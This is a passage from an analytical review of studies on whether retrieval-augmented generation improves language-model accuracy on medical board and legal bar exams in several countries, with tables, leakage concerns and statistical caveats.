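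The anesthesiology result is weaker. Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 350 questions from a review book, with passages retrieved from the textbook *Miller's Anesthesia*. They tried 36 combinations of embedding model, number of passages and sampling settings. The best combination raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.6%, or 22 more correct answers. Most of the 36 did not differ significantly from closed-book answering after correction for multiple comparisons. Another version, in which the model first judged whether the passages were relevant and ignored them if not, gained at most 4.9 percentage points.

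*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) includes a small retrieval experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a clinical exam for doctors in Sweden. With retrieval, accuracy rose from 52.15% to 65.57%, above the exam's 60% pass mark.

The last column of the table divides the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong without retrieval. The result is the net proportion of errors that retrieval removed, which makes weak and strong models easier to compare.

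| Exam | Model | Questions | Closed-book | With retrieval | Change | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | DeepSeek R1 | 449 | 86.9 | 88.1 | +1.2 | 9% |
| Cardiology | GPT-4o | 449 | 80.9 | 84.9 | +4.0 | 21% |
| Cardiology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 449 | 76.6 | 86.0 | +9.4 | 40% |
| Cardiology | Mistral Large 2 | 449 | 73.7 | 78.0 | +4.3 | 16% |
| Cardiology | Llama 3.1 8B | 449 | 24.9 | 57.5 | +32.6 | 43% |
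| Orthopedics | GPT-4-turbo | 1,023 | 64.9 | 73.8 | +8.9 | 25% |
| Medical physics (Japan) | GPT-4o | 709 | 77.0 | 84.6 | +7.6 | 33% |
| Radiology (Japan) | GPT-4o | 391 | 74.9 | 82.1 | +7.2 | 29% |
| Radiation oncology (Japan) | GPT-4o | 232 | 55.6 | 71.7 | +16.1 | 36% |
| Anesthesiology | Llama 3 8B | 350 | 50.3 | 56.6 | +6.3 | 13% |
| Clinical exam (Sweden) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 535 and 488 | 52.2 | 65.6 | +13.4 | 28% |

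Most of these gains are well above the one or two points that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained or lost on MedQA in MIRAGE.

### Do models gain more where they know less?

Retrieval adds more points on specialist and non-English medical exams. On the Japanese physicist exam, it helped most on the topics where GPT-4o was weakest. The seven topics with the lowest closed-book scores gained 11.4 points on average, and the other seven gained 4.3. On radiation law and medical ethics, where many rules are specific to Japan, GPT-4o's score rose from 54% to 74%. On statistics, it already scored 100% without retrieval, so it could not improve.

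But retrieval removed about a third of the errors in both groups, so it was no more effective per wrong answer on the topics the model knew poorly. This fits the formula for fixes and breaks if the fix rate is roughly constant and breaks are few. Each topic has only 23 to 94 questions, however, so the figures for single topics are noisy.

The starting score doesn't determine the gain either. In cardiology, Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Opus both scored between 73% and 74% without retrieval. Retrieval added 4.3 points to Mistral's score and nearly 10 to Claude's. Both used the same corpus and search engine, so the difference must lie in how well each model wrote its query or used the retrieved text. Tarabanis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two effects.

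A low closed-book score may also have little to do with medical knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B was biased toward answer A in the cardiology test, which helps explain why it got only a quarter of the questions right. With retrieval, the bias disappeared and the score more than doubled. Tarabanis and colleagues count this as a benefit of retrieval, but another change to the prompt might have had the same effect, as with the weak baselines on MedQA. The 32.6-point gain therefore can't be read as knowledge gained from cardiology textbooks.

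The Swedish baseline has a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52% closed-book, while Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller Google model from the year before, scored 61% on the same exam, and o3, GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude 3.5 scored between 86% and 88%. The marking script rejects any response that isn't in exactly the requested form, such as one that leaves out the option's letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6% because it declined most of the questions and advised seeing a doctor. Gemini's low score may also reflect how it phrased its answers.

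The Swedish scores don't seem to cover the same questions either. Moëll and colleagues report that the retrieval experiment used 488 questions, and its score of 65.57% matches 320 correct answers out of 488. The score without retrieval, 52.15%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 488, but it does match 279 out of the full 535. Depending on how the model did without retrieval on the 47 questions left out of the experiment, its gain on the shared questions could be from 8 to 18 points.

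The two American studies with the most questions also call for caution because their prompts didn't ask models to reason before answering. The cardiology prompt told the models to give the letter first and the explanation afterward, and the orthopedic prompt forbade any justification. Sultana and colleagues found on MedQA that a gain of five points from retrieval can shrink to less than one when the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek R1, which reasons first by design, had the smallest gain of the 14 cardiology models, though it also had the fewest errors left to correct. Rewriting the question as a query also gave the other models a chance to work on the problem that they didn't have closed-book. Neither study ran a fair test, which would let every model reason in both conditions.

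### Does the corpus have to match the exam?

The Japanese radiologist exam comes close to a natural experiment on whether coverage matters, because one model used the same radiotherapy corpus on several subjects. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.9% to 88.3% on the 83 radiation oncology questions, but only from 72.7% to 76.8% on the 195 diagnostic radiology questions, which the corpus covered less directly. The starting scores were similar, so the difference supports the idea that coverage matters. However, the gains amount to few questions, a net ten in radiation oncology and eight in diagnostic radiology. On the physicist exam, the score on the 50 radiation oncology questions rose only four points with the same corpus.

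Retrieval can help when the answer depends on a specific recommendation that the search can find. One question asked which treatment is inappropriate for limited-stage small cell lung cancer. Without retrieval, GPT-4o wrongly chose precisely targeted radiotherapy for patients with early disease who can't have surgery. With help from the 2022 Japanese lung cancer guidelines in the corpus, it correctly chose an immunotherapy drug that those guidelines recommended only for a different type of lung cancer.

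Related text can also mislead the model. GPT-4o answered a question about radiotherapy equipment correctly without retrieval, but with retrieval it chose a statement that medical accelerators speed up electrons with a high-frequency magnetic field, when they use an electric field. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages discussed the two fields together and blurred the distinction. On all three exams, retrieval corrected many more answers than it made wrong.

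A well-matched corpus doesn't guarantee a large gain. Retrieval from *Miller's Anesthesia* removed only 13% of Llama 3 8B's errors on an anesthesiology exam. The usual explanation would predict more, since the book is an obvious match for the exam and the model got half the questions wrong without it. Part of the problem was that the first version of the system cut the book into fixed-size pieces, which left clipped sentences and stray page headers in the passages. The choice of embedding model also mattered. One trained on medical text did best on a small set of sample questions, but a general one did better on the 350 exam questions.

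### When does matching become leakage?

Giving a model the books that candidates study is legitimate, since a hospital could do the same. But text written to answer the exam's own questions is leakage, because the model can then score well by reading an answer key, which it wouldn't have for a new patient.

The anesthesiology study tested both conditions. After the textbook experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced *Miller's* with the answer explanations from the review book that had supplied the questions. With the right explanation placed directly in the prompt, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 96%. When the explanation had to be retrieved from among 263 others, and in some tests hundreds more, the model scored between 87% and 89% in the conditions they report in figures. Llama 3 8B, which had gained six points from the textbook, went from 49% to 70% with the pool of 263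 explanations. The later tests also used a better embedding model and split the text more carefully, so the change of corpus may not account for the whole difference.

As a version of the gold condition, these tests show that a small model can use the right passage when it gets one, and that search is the main obstacle. The researchers reviewed 24 questions that Qwen3-32B got right when given the explanation and wrong when it had to search, and found that the search had missed the key evidence in 19. A textbook search does not reach the 89% and 96% scores in the paper's abstract. Nguyen and colleagues make this distinction in their conclusion, where they call the textbook gain modest.

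In the orthopedic study, Eskenazi and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by leaving out *Orthopaedic Knowledge Update*, a textbook series that contains some of the bank's questions. They kept the three-volume *AAOS Comprehensive Orthopaedic Review*, from the academy that also publishes the question bank. Its third volume was the most cited source on 15 of the 19 component exams, including spine, shoulder, tumors and pediatrics, which would be odd for a volume on one part of the subject. The researchers also noticed that the search sometimes returned practice questions from the textbooks, without answers. The third volume may therefore consist largely of practice questions. If any of them overlapped with the bank and came with answers, some of the 8.9 points would be due to leakage. Eskenazi and colleagues don't report checking for this. On the one component exam with a significant gain,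 *Orthopaedic Knowledge Update 11*, 60% of the citations came from that volume.

Takahashi and colleagues cite an American result in support of their own, but it raises a similar doubt. Thaker and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's score from 79.9% to 85.6% on 298 questions from a radiology in-training exam, using a retrieval corpus that included textbooks, guidelines and question-and-answer banks. If the banks overlapped with the exam, the 5.7-point gain is weaker evidence that retrieval helps.

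Leakage can occur without copied questions if the added text is matched to the test. The Swedish researchers warn that their result "should be taken with caution" because they made the benchmark, knew its questions and could add context tailored to the answers. They think the experiment shows that context can help with specific questions but leaves open whether retrieval improves medical understanding. Other studies match the source to the questions by design. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without a German cancer guideline on 50 questions derived from that guideline. *MedHopper*, a system for questions that need several facts, uses Wikipedia as a corpus because the test questions came from Wikipedia pages. Like the gold condition, such designs give an upper estimate of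 what retrieval would add in practice.

By this standard, the Japanese result is the most convincing of the five. Practicing specialists chose the books based on what they use at work, the exams came from outside the team, and the gain held across three exams and 1,332 questions. The researchers may have helped retrieval slightly by removing questions whose answers had changed with newer guidelines, because an up-to-date corpus would have contradicted the older exam answers.

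### Does language make a difference?

GPT-4o is the only model here with results in both English and another language. Retrieval added 4.0 points in English on cardiology, 5.7 on the American radiation oncology questions, and between 7.2 and 16.1 on the Japanese exams. The point gains were larger in Japanese, but the model also made more errors there without retrieval. Retrieval cut errors by 28% on the American radiation oncology questions, close to the 29% to 36% reduction on the Japanese exams.

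The exams also differ in content. A question on Japanese radiation law is hard for a model in any language because the rule is specific to Japan. None of the five studies isolated the effect of language, which would require asking the same questions in two languages and supplying equivalent passages in both.

Two findings suggest that retrieval does not help more simply because an exam is not in English. The strongest models in the Swedish benchmark scored above 80% on the clinical exam without retrieval, so Swedish was not a great barrier for them. Retrieval can also work less well outside English, because embedding models and language models are trained on less text in other languages. Nguyen and colleagues cite MedExpQA, a multilingual medical benchmark from 2024. Even with retrieval, accuracy on it reached about 75% in English and was about ten points lower in the other languages. How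 much a model gains from retrieval in different languages also depends on its size.

### The pooled estimate

Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) combined results from across biomedicine in a systematic review and meta-analysis, *Improving large language model applications in biomedicine with retrieval-augmented generation*. From 20 studies they estimated an odds ratio of 1.35 in favor of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.35 multiplies them by 1.35. For closed-book accuracy *p* and odds ratio *R*, accuracy with retrieval is

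*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)

The same odds ratio means much less for a strong model than for a weak one.

| Closed-book accuracy | With retrieval | Gain in points | Gain at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 6.9 | 4.1 to 9.7 |
| 90% | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.2 |

The second row is based on the doubtful assumption that the odds ratio stays the same as models improve. On the cardiology questions it was about 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for DeepSeek R1. If the odds ratio can vary this much on one exam with one corpus, we can't infer much about any particular system from an average over many tasks. The pooled studies also didn't all test models on multiple-choice questions. In one, by Zakka and colleagues, physicians graded free-text answers to 314 clinical questions. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty of the average, so the effect in a new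 setting could easily fall outside it.

Small studies may inflate the average. In the anesthesiology experiments, Nguyen and colleagues first tuned their system on 46 sample questions, where the best setting scored 71.7%, about 15 points above the closed-book model. On the 350 questions, the best gain was 6.3 points. If they had stopped after the first test and published the best setting, they would have reported more than twice that gain. Many teams test specialist systems they built themselves, and a disappointing prototype is less likely to become a paper.

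Some negative results have been published. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a study in which Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three commercial models about antibiotics to prevent infection of the heart lining. Retrieval barely changed accuracy for one model and lowered it for the other two. Small-study bias would also make gains shrink as the number of questions grows, and the specialist exams don't show that pattern. The orthopedic set, the largest, gained 8.9 points and the 709 physicist questions gained 7.6, both more than the 350 anesthesiology questions. Selective publication therefore probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, but it makes the 1.35 estimate more likely to be too high than too low, especially for a model that already answers nine out of ten questions correctly.

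## Does retrieval raise scores on law exams?

Retrieval has so far added little or nothing to scores on US bar exam questions, but it has added ten points or more on some other legal tests. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o-mini's score by half a percentage point on bar questions and by 23.5 points on yes/no questions about state housing law. Gains on exams from Korea, Romania and Japan mostly fall in between. Many of these experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons still help explain when retrieval works in law.

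### Bar questions and housing questions

The bar test consists of the 3,010 four-option questions described earlier. The housing test has 6,853 questions, such as whether Alabama law specifies rebuttals for tenants facing eviction. They come from a database of eviction law. To build it, legally trained researchers and students looked up each answer in each state's law and cited the supporting statutes. Zheng and colleagues turned the database's multiple-answer questions into yes/no questions, one per option, to simplify grading.

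The bar corpus has about 857,000 passages, and its court decisions date from 2019 to 2021. The housing corpus has 1,837,403 statute passages, but each search covered only the relevant state's statutes, between 10,676 and 155,974 passages depending on the state.

Law students chose the gold passages for the past bar exams. They used study guides, reference works and the commercial answer keys to identify the rule and collect search terms, then wrote queries by hand for Westlaw, a commercial legal database. One query was "due process" /p "termination", which finds documents with both terms in the same paragraph. Choosing the passages took six to nine months.

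The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is the gain from retrieved passages divided by the gain from gold passages, or the share of the possible gain that the search achieved.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Retrieved | Gold passage | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | GPT-4o-mini | 49.73 | 50.23 | 62.76 | 4% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3 8B | 37.84 | 42.46 | 57.38 | 24% |
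| Bar exam | Llama 3 70B | 52.22 | not tested | 68.80 | |
| Housing | GPT-4o-mini | 48.18 | 71.71 | 77.98 | 79% |
| Housing | Llama 3 8B | 58.81 | 69.03 | 75.27 | 62% |

The scores with retrieval come from the study's best dense retriever, using queries to which GPT-3.5 had added a likely legal rule. A basic search would therefore probably do worse on the bar exam. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 0.50 points on that exam is too small to distinguish from zero. Llama 3 8B gained more, but it started 12 points lower than GPT-4o-mini and stayed below 60% even with gold passages.

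### Why the right passage is hard to find

One bar question concerns Pauline, a prominent figure in the women's liberation movement who has had a baby and refuses to name the father. A local newspaper starts a series called "The Perils of Pauline". Its first article correctly reports that when Pauline was born, people rumored that her mother's husband was not her father. The article names her supposed father as Albert, a retired man who once had minor roles in two films. Pauline sues for invasion of privacy.

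The gold passage lists defenses to a claim for public disclosure of private facts, such as a legitimate public interest in those facts, and states that truth is not a defense. It doesn't mention newspapers, rumors or fathers, and it contains the word "birth" only because birth dates are a matter of public record. To know what to look for, a person has to recognize the type of claim and think of the likely defense. A word search gives weight to details that the question's author made up.

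Zheng and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between each question and its gold passage on a scale from 0 to 1, with rare shared words counting for more. The average was 0.07 for bar questions and 0.27 for a standard set of ordinary search questions. When they searched with the bar question as written, BM25 ranked the gold passage in the top ten for 5.0% of questions, and four dense retrievers did so for 5.3% to 15.3%.

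The highest of these figures is doubtful. The same retriever had a recall of 3.3% on the past exams and 11.9% on the commercial questions, so the combined average can't exceed 11.9%. The average weighted by number of questions is about 8%. Retrieval is much harder for the past exams, where BM25 found the gold passage for fewer than 1% of questions. Their gold passages state only the rule, whereas those for the commercial questions are explanations that often repeat facts from the question.

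Word overlap can't be the whole explanation, because housing questions share almost as few words with their statutes. Their average overlap is 0.09, yet the retrievers placed at least one gold statute in the top ten for 34% to 65% of the questions. A housing question has about 15 tokens instead of more than 150, so it contains few misleading details. It also names its subject, and the search is limited to one state. Alabama's statutes use "defense" and "counterclaim" where the question uses "rebuttals", but the word "tenant" alone rules out most of the state's laws.

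Low recall also understates how well the bar search works, because courts restate common rules many times and the students labeled only one passage per question. Llama 3 8B gained 4.6 points from a single retrieved passage, although that was the labeled passage for at most 2.8% of the questions. If only labeled passages helped, the gain would have been about half a point. Either other passages stated the law well enough to help, or adding any text changed how the model chose among the options. The study didn't test irrelevant passages, which could have separated these explanations.

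### How much of the housing gain comes from the statutes?

GPT-4o-mini scored 48% closed-book on the housing questions, which is no better than a coin toss. Llama 3 8B scored more than ten points higher, even though it did much worse than GPT-4o-mini on the bar exam. This suggests that something other than a lack of legal knowledge lowered GPT-4o-mini's score.

Another condition in the same experiment supports that suspicion. Zheng and colleagues gave the models no retrieved document, only a legal rule that GPT-3.5 had written from memory. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 68.5%, so it gained about 20 of the 23.5 points without a corpus. Llama 3 8B scored 70.2% with GPT-3.5's rule, slightly more than with the retrieved statute. States share many eviction rules, so a general statement may often be enough. The closed-book prompt may also have worked poorly for GPT-4o-mini. If 68.5% is the starting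 point, retrieval captured about a third of the remaining gain, not 79%.

On the bar exam, the written rules lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 1.8 points, possibly because some of the rules were wrong. For Pauline's case, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote that the truth of the article could be a defense, which is the mistake that the gold passage warns against.

### Other models on the US bar exam

*ARGUS* (2026) mainly studies employment-discrimination complaints, but it also tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on 100 bar questions with the same corpus of court decisions. The model scored 76% closed-book, 73% with passages from BM25 and 79% with the gold passage. BM25 had the gold passage in its first ten results for only one question. Three-point differences could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that retrieval did harm. But the gold passage seems to help this model less than it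 helped GPT-4o-mini, which gained 13 points from it on the larger set.

*LRAGE* (2025) presents a tool for testing legal retrieval systems and tries it on the same bar questions, among others. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 51.3%, close to the earlier figures. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.0% to 41.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 76.1% to 68.4%. These percentages match a set of 117 questions, so GPT-4o-mini got three more right, while the smaller Llama model got seven fewer and the larger one nine fewer. With so few questions the results are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that the gain on the US bar exam grows as models improve.

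### Korea: a gain for GPT-4o, but not for a small model

The Korean experiments in *LRAGE* use the multiple-choice part of the 2024 Korean bar exam. The researchers supplied three documents per question, either from a collection of Korean statutes and court decisions or from the Korean Wikipedia. These are the accuracies with BM25 retrieval, in percent.

| Model | Documents | Civil law | Public law | Criminal law |
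|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statutes and decisions | 28.6 | 35.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia | 27.1 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | None | 44.3 | 57.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | Statutes and decisions | 57.1 | 55.0 | 50.0 |

The percentages are consistent with 70 questions in civil law and 40 in each of the other subjects. On that basis, GPT-4o went from 67 to 82 correct answers out of 150, a gain of ten percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 37 to 39. Llama's closed-book scores are close to what guessing would produce, so its changes in single subjects mean little. It lost six questions in criminal law, five of which it also lost with Wikipedia, so the content of the court decisions is unlikely to be the cause. The corpus treats each judgment as one document, and a small model may have had trouble with three long documents in its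 prompt.

Llama's civil-law score also depended on the retriever. Two general-purpose dense retrievers lowered it to 21.4% and 15.7%, while a cross-encoder that reranked the BM25 results raised it to 31.4%.

### Romania: small gains, and more from training

*GRAF* (Craciun, Smădu and colleagues, 2025) presents JuRO, a dataset of 10,836 questions from three kinds of Romanian legal exam. The exams are for entering the judicial system, entering the bar, and promoting judges and prosecutors. Each question has three options. Promotion questions have one correct answer, and the others have one or two. The paper's legal corpus contains successive versions of 93 laws, about 330,000 articles in all.

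The study used small language models (FLAN-T5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Craciun and colleagues report the main results under the single label "LLM", without saying which model produced each score. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those of the same kind of model after training on exam questions and those of the researchers' own method.

| Exam | Closed-book | With retrieval | Trained, no retrieval | GRAF |
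|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 45.4 | 51.8 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| Entrance | 28.4 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 58.8 |
| Bar | 22.2 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |

Retrieval raised all three scores, but the gain of 1.5 points on the entrance exam is only three of 204 questions. On the promotion exam, accuracy with retrieval rose by 18 points in commercial law and 15 in family law, stayed the same in international law and fell by two points in civil procedure. Training on exam questions helped more than retrieval on every exam, just as medical training helped Gemma more than retrieval did on MedQA.

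GRAF combines retrieval with training. A language model breaks the question and one of its options into simple claims, each relating two things. The system looks for related entries in a knowledge graph, a network of about 160,000 legal concepts, people and objects that a language model extracted from the laws. A neural network then scores the option by comparing the claims with the relations in the graph.

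Retrieval is not the main reason for the high scores in the last column. When Craciun and colleagues removed the knowledge graph from a version that scored 55.6% on the promotion exam, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, so most of the advantage over an ordinary language model must come from the model's training.

### Japan: a large gain for a 2026 model

The clearest gain on a complete law exam comes from a Japanese study, *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026). Shin adapted the open model Qwen3.8-27B to Japanese law and measured each step separately, which distinguishes the effect of retrieval from that of later training. Shin is affiliated with the company that offers the finished system.

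The multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam has 77 questions on constitutional, civil and criminal law, worth 175 points. The corpus contains the current text of 8,141 laws, split into 392,422 articles, and summaries of 30,884 court decisions. The first version of the search combined BM25 with a dense retriever and reranked the results. The improved version also looked up any article that a question cited by number and searched separately for each statement in the question. The scores below are in points, for models that Shin did not train on law.

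| Model | Exam | Pass mark | Closed-book | First search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2024 | 93 | 79 | 104 | 111.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 99 | 88 | 105 | 108.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2024 | 93 | 69 | 83 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 99 | 76 | 78 | 101 |

With the improved search, Qwen3.8-27B gained 33 points (19 percentage points) on the 2024 exam and 20 points (12 percentage points) on the 2026 exam. These gains raised its total above the pass mark in both years.

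Qwen's scores with the improved search are averages over four runs, but the other scores come from one run each. Shin found that the same system's score could vary by 10 to 16 points between runs. The table's 2024 score for the first search, for example, is 104, but the average over four runs was 96.8. Gemma's two-point gain with that search in 2026 is therefore too small to show an improvement. The overall gain is too consistent to be noise, though. In six exam years between 2019 and 2026, single runs of Qwen3.8-27B scored 16 to 42 points higher with the improved search than closed-book.

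Shin also ran the gold condition, in which the right articles are supplied, on two other Japanese tests. On 511 true-or-false statements about the Civil Code, accuracy was 64.8% closed-book, 79.5% with retrieved articles and 80.6% in the gold condition. Retrieval thus achieved 93% of the gain that came from supplying the right articles. On 140 questions about more specialized statutes, the scores were 58.0%, 77.0% and 93.6%, so retrieval achieved 53% of that gain.

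Both shares are far above the 4% for GPT-4o-mini on the US bar exam, and the search results may explain why. For the Civil Code statements, the system placed a correct article among its first three results 89% of the time. These statements are already in legal language, whereas Pauline's question is written as a story. One statement from the 2026 bar exam, for example, is that a person who manages another's affairs without being asked must take the same care as with their own property. Searching for those words leads almost directly to the article that sets the standard of care, and the model then only has to compare the statement with the article.

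### Does national statute law gain more than US common law?

A common explanation for such differences is that models' training data covers US law well, because so much of it is online in English, and covers the statutes of smaller or non-English-speaking countries less well. Retrieval would then help more on those countries' exams. The Japanese and Korean gains fit this explanation. So does the one comparison that kept the model, tool and retriever the same, in which Llama 3.1 8B lost six points on the US bar exam and gained about one on the Korean exam. But with 117 and 150 questions, that difference could be chance.

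Which country's law an exam covers is probably not the most important factor. The housing questions are about US law in English, and retrieval helped with them, though by less than the headline figure. Models are also sometimes familiar with national statutes already. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model answered 92.7% of exam questions correctly without retrieval, which left little room for a gain.

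German public law is a harder test of retrieval. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, gave models 81 practice cases for the German state exam and asked for a full legal opinion on each. Three of the models also graded all the opinions from 0 to 100 against a reference solution. The search corpus contained 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law. Across seven models and eight search methods, the largest gain was 4.1 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 43.8 to 47.9. Three of the seven models had no significant gain with any method, and ordinary hybrid search lowered the score of Mistral Small 3.2 by 2.5 points.

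Poor search was only part of the problem, because scores rose by just two to six points when Zubaer and colleagues gave the models the text of the provisions cited in the reference solution. They also asked the models to recite 100 of these provisions from memory. The three that recited worst (Magistral Small, Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral Small 3.2) gained the least from receiving the text, between 2.2 and 3.2 points, while the other four gained between 4.1 and 5.9. This suggests that missing statute text was not the main obstacle and that a model needs some knowledge of the law to use its text. No human examiner graded the opinions, however, so small differences between models are uncertain.

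Even fully codified law can be hard to search using the facts of a case. German exam cases have the same search problem as American ones, because they raise legal concepts that courts and scholars developed and that statutes rarely mention. Zubaer and colleagues searched for a set of such terms and found them in 0.39% of statute passages but 38.5% of court decisions. Greek bar questions are hard to search with because they use everyday language and often have more than one relevant article, as 56.9% of the queries in *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) do.

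The contrast between statutes and court decisions appears even within the Japanese exam. After further training, and with each answer chosen by a vote across four runs, Shin's system earned 87% of the points in civil law and 80% in criminal law, but only 49% in constitutional law. Without the further training, the model did no better in constitutional law using the same search. Shin attributes the weakness to questions that depend on how courts have reasoned about rights, where a corpus made up mostly of statutes helps least.

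## Does the gain depend on the type of question?

There is only weak evidence that retrieval helps more on multiple-answer and written questions, where a model has to get several things right at once, than on simple single-answer questions, which it can often answer from memory or by elimination. Scoring rules can make the same improvement look larger in one format than in another, and some of the largest gains have come on the simplest questions. For example, Zheng and colleagues found a 23.5-point gain on yes/no questions in housing law.

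A direct test would give one model single-answer and multiple-answer questions of similar difficulty, with and without retrieved passages. The Romanian legal exams are the closest to such a test. Retrieval added 6.4 points on the promotion exam, where every question has one correct answer, and 1.5 and 5.4 points on the two exams whose questions have one or two. The gain was larger on the single-answer exam, contrary to the claim, but the exams also differ in content, and the scores may come from different models.

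Two teams tested the same models on both multiple-choice and written medical questions. On the written questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found very small gains from retrieval and Li and Zhu found large ones, but the two teams measured quality in very different ways.

### How the scoring rule changes the gain

Suppose a model must judge whether each of a question's four options is correct. It gets credit only if all four judgments are right. If each judgment is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the model gets credit with probability *q*⁴. Raising *q* from 0.80 to 0.90 then raises accuracy on whole questions from 0.41 to 0.66, a gain of about 25 points.

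On a single-answer question, the model knows that only one option is correct and can use its other judgments to eliminate options. Suppose it chooses at random among the options it judged correct, or among all four if it rejected them all. Its accuracy is then

*q*(1 − *q*⁴) / 4(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*³ / 4

The first term covers cases where the model accepts the correct option, alone or with others, and the second covers lucky guesses after it has rejected every option. The table compares the two formats when the model's ability to judge options improves by the same amount.

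| Accuracy per option | Multiple-answer question | Single-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 6.3% → 13.0% (+6.7) | 25.0% → 34.8% (+9.8) |
| 70% → 80% | 24.0% → 41.0% (+17.0) | 46.9% → 61.6% (+14.7) |
| 80% → 90% | 41.0% → 65.6% (+24.6) | 61.6% → 79.2% (+17.6) |

The multiple-answer format increases the gain only for a model that is already fairly good. A weak model gains less, because judging one more option correctly rarely makes its whole answer correct. The larger gain in the last row doesn't mean that the documents were more useful for multiple-answer questions. Retrieval halves the model's errors per option in both formats, and the share of previously wrong questions that it then gets right is slightly smaller in the multiple-answer format (42%, compared with 46%).

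The model also starts from a higher score on single-answer questions, which leaves less room for improvement. If a question is simple enough, the model already answers it correctly without retrieval, so adding a passage can't improve the answer but could make it wrong.

A model's errors on the four options are probably not independent. Several options often depend on the same rule, so one good passage may correct the model's judgment of all of them. A model that misunderstands the facts may also misjudge them all. In the extreme case, where the model always gets all four right or all four wrong, raising accuracy per option from 0.80 to 0.90 raises accuracy per question by only 10 percentage points.

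Options can also depend on different rules, and then the search has to find a passage for each rule. If it finds only one passage, and the model becomes certain about that option but does not improve on the other three, whole-question accuracy rises from 41% to 51%. Uneven difficulty lowers whole-question accuracy. A model that is 99% accurate on two options and 61% accurate on the other two averages 80%, but it gets all four right on only 36% of questions, compared with 41% if it were 80% accurate on each. A passage that corrects three judgments but introduces an error in the fourth still leaves the whole question wrong.

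### Chinese exam questions

Su and colleagues tested three early chat models on JEC-QA, the Chinese judicial exam set, in 2024. The models answered directly, either closed-book or with ten retrieved articles of legislation. The articles were retrieved by either BM25 or a dense retriever that the team had trained on legal questions from the public. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Questions | Closed-book | BM25 | Dense retriever |
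|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Knowledge | 20.6 | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| ChatGPT | Case analysis | 18.7 | 23.3 | 19.3 |
| ChatGLM | Knowledge | 19.4 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| ChatGLM | Case analysis | 18.5 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Baichuan | Knowledge | 26.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Baichuan | Case analysis | 23.1 | 23.3 | 23.8 |

Every score rose with retrieval. ChatGPT with BM25 gained 8.7 points on knowledge questions and 4.6 on case analysis, while the other two models gained at most 4.3.

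According to Zhong and colleagues, who built the question set, about half of its questions have a single answer. Su and colleagues describe the whole set as multiple-answer, but the builders are the better authority. *Lawyer LLaMA* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes the set as "multiple-choice and multiple-answer" and notes that many of the exam's questions have several correct answers, which also fits a mixture better. If the builders' counts are right, each score in the table averages over both formats, and the gain could have come mainly from either one.

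On this mix of single-answer and multiple-answer questions, someone who guessed at random but knew which questions had a single answer would get about 16% right. Without retrieval, ChatGPT and ChatGLM scored only a few points higher.

The clearest pattern in the table is that knowledge questions gained more than case-analysis questions for all three models and both retrievers, with average gains of 4.2 and 1.3 points. As with the Japanese statements and the American bar questions, legal terms are probably easier to search with than a story, and in a case the model still has to apply the article to the facts.

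Training a dense retriever on real questions didn't help ChatGPT. On questions from the public, this retriever found 61% of the relevant articles in its first ten results, compared with 39% for BM25, yet ChatGPT did better on the exam with BM25. Su and colleagues suggest that different models work better with different retrievers. It may also be that a retriever that is better at finding articles for everyday questions isn't better for exam questions.

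### Splitting joint questions in Japan

Many questions on the Japanese bar exam ask about several statements at once. One constitutional law question has three statements, each true or false, and the candidate must choose the correct combination out of eight. Researchers have tested models both on whole questions and on separate statements, and the scores differ greatly.

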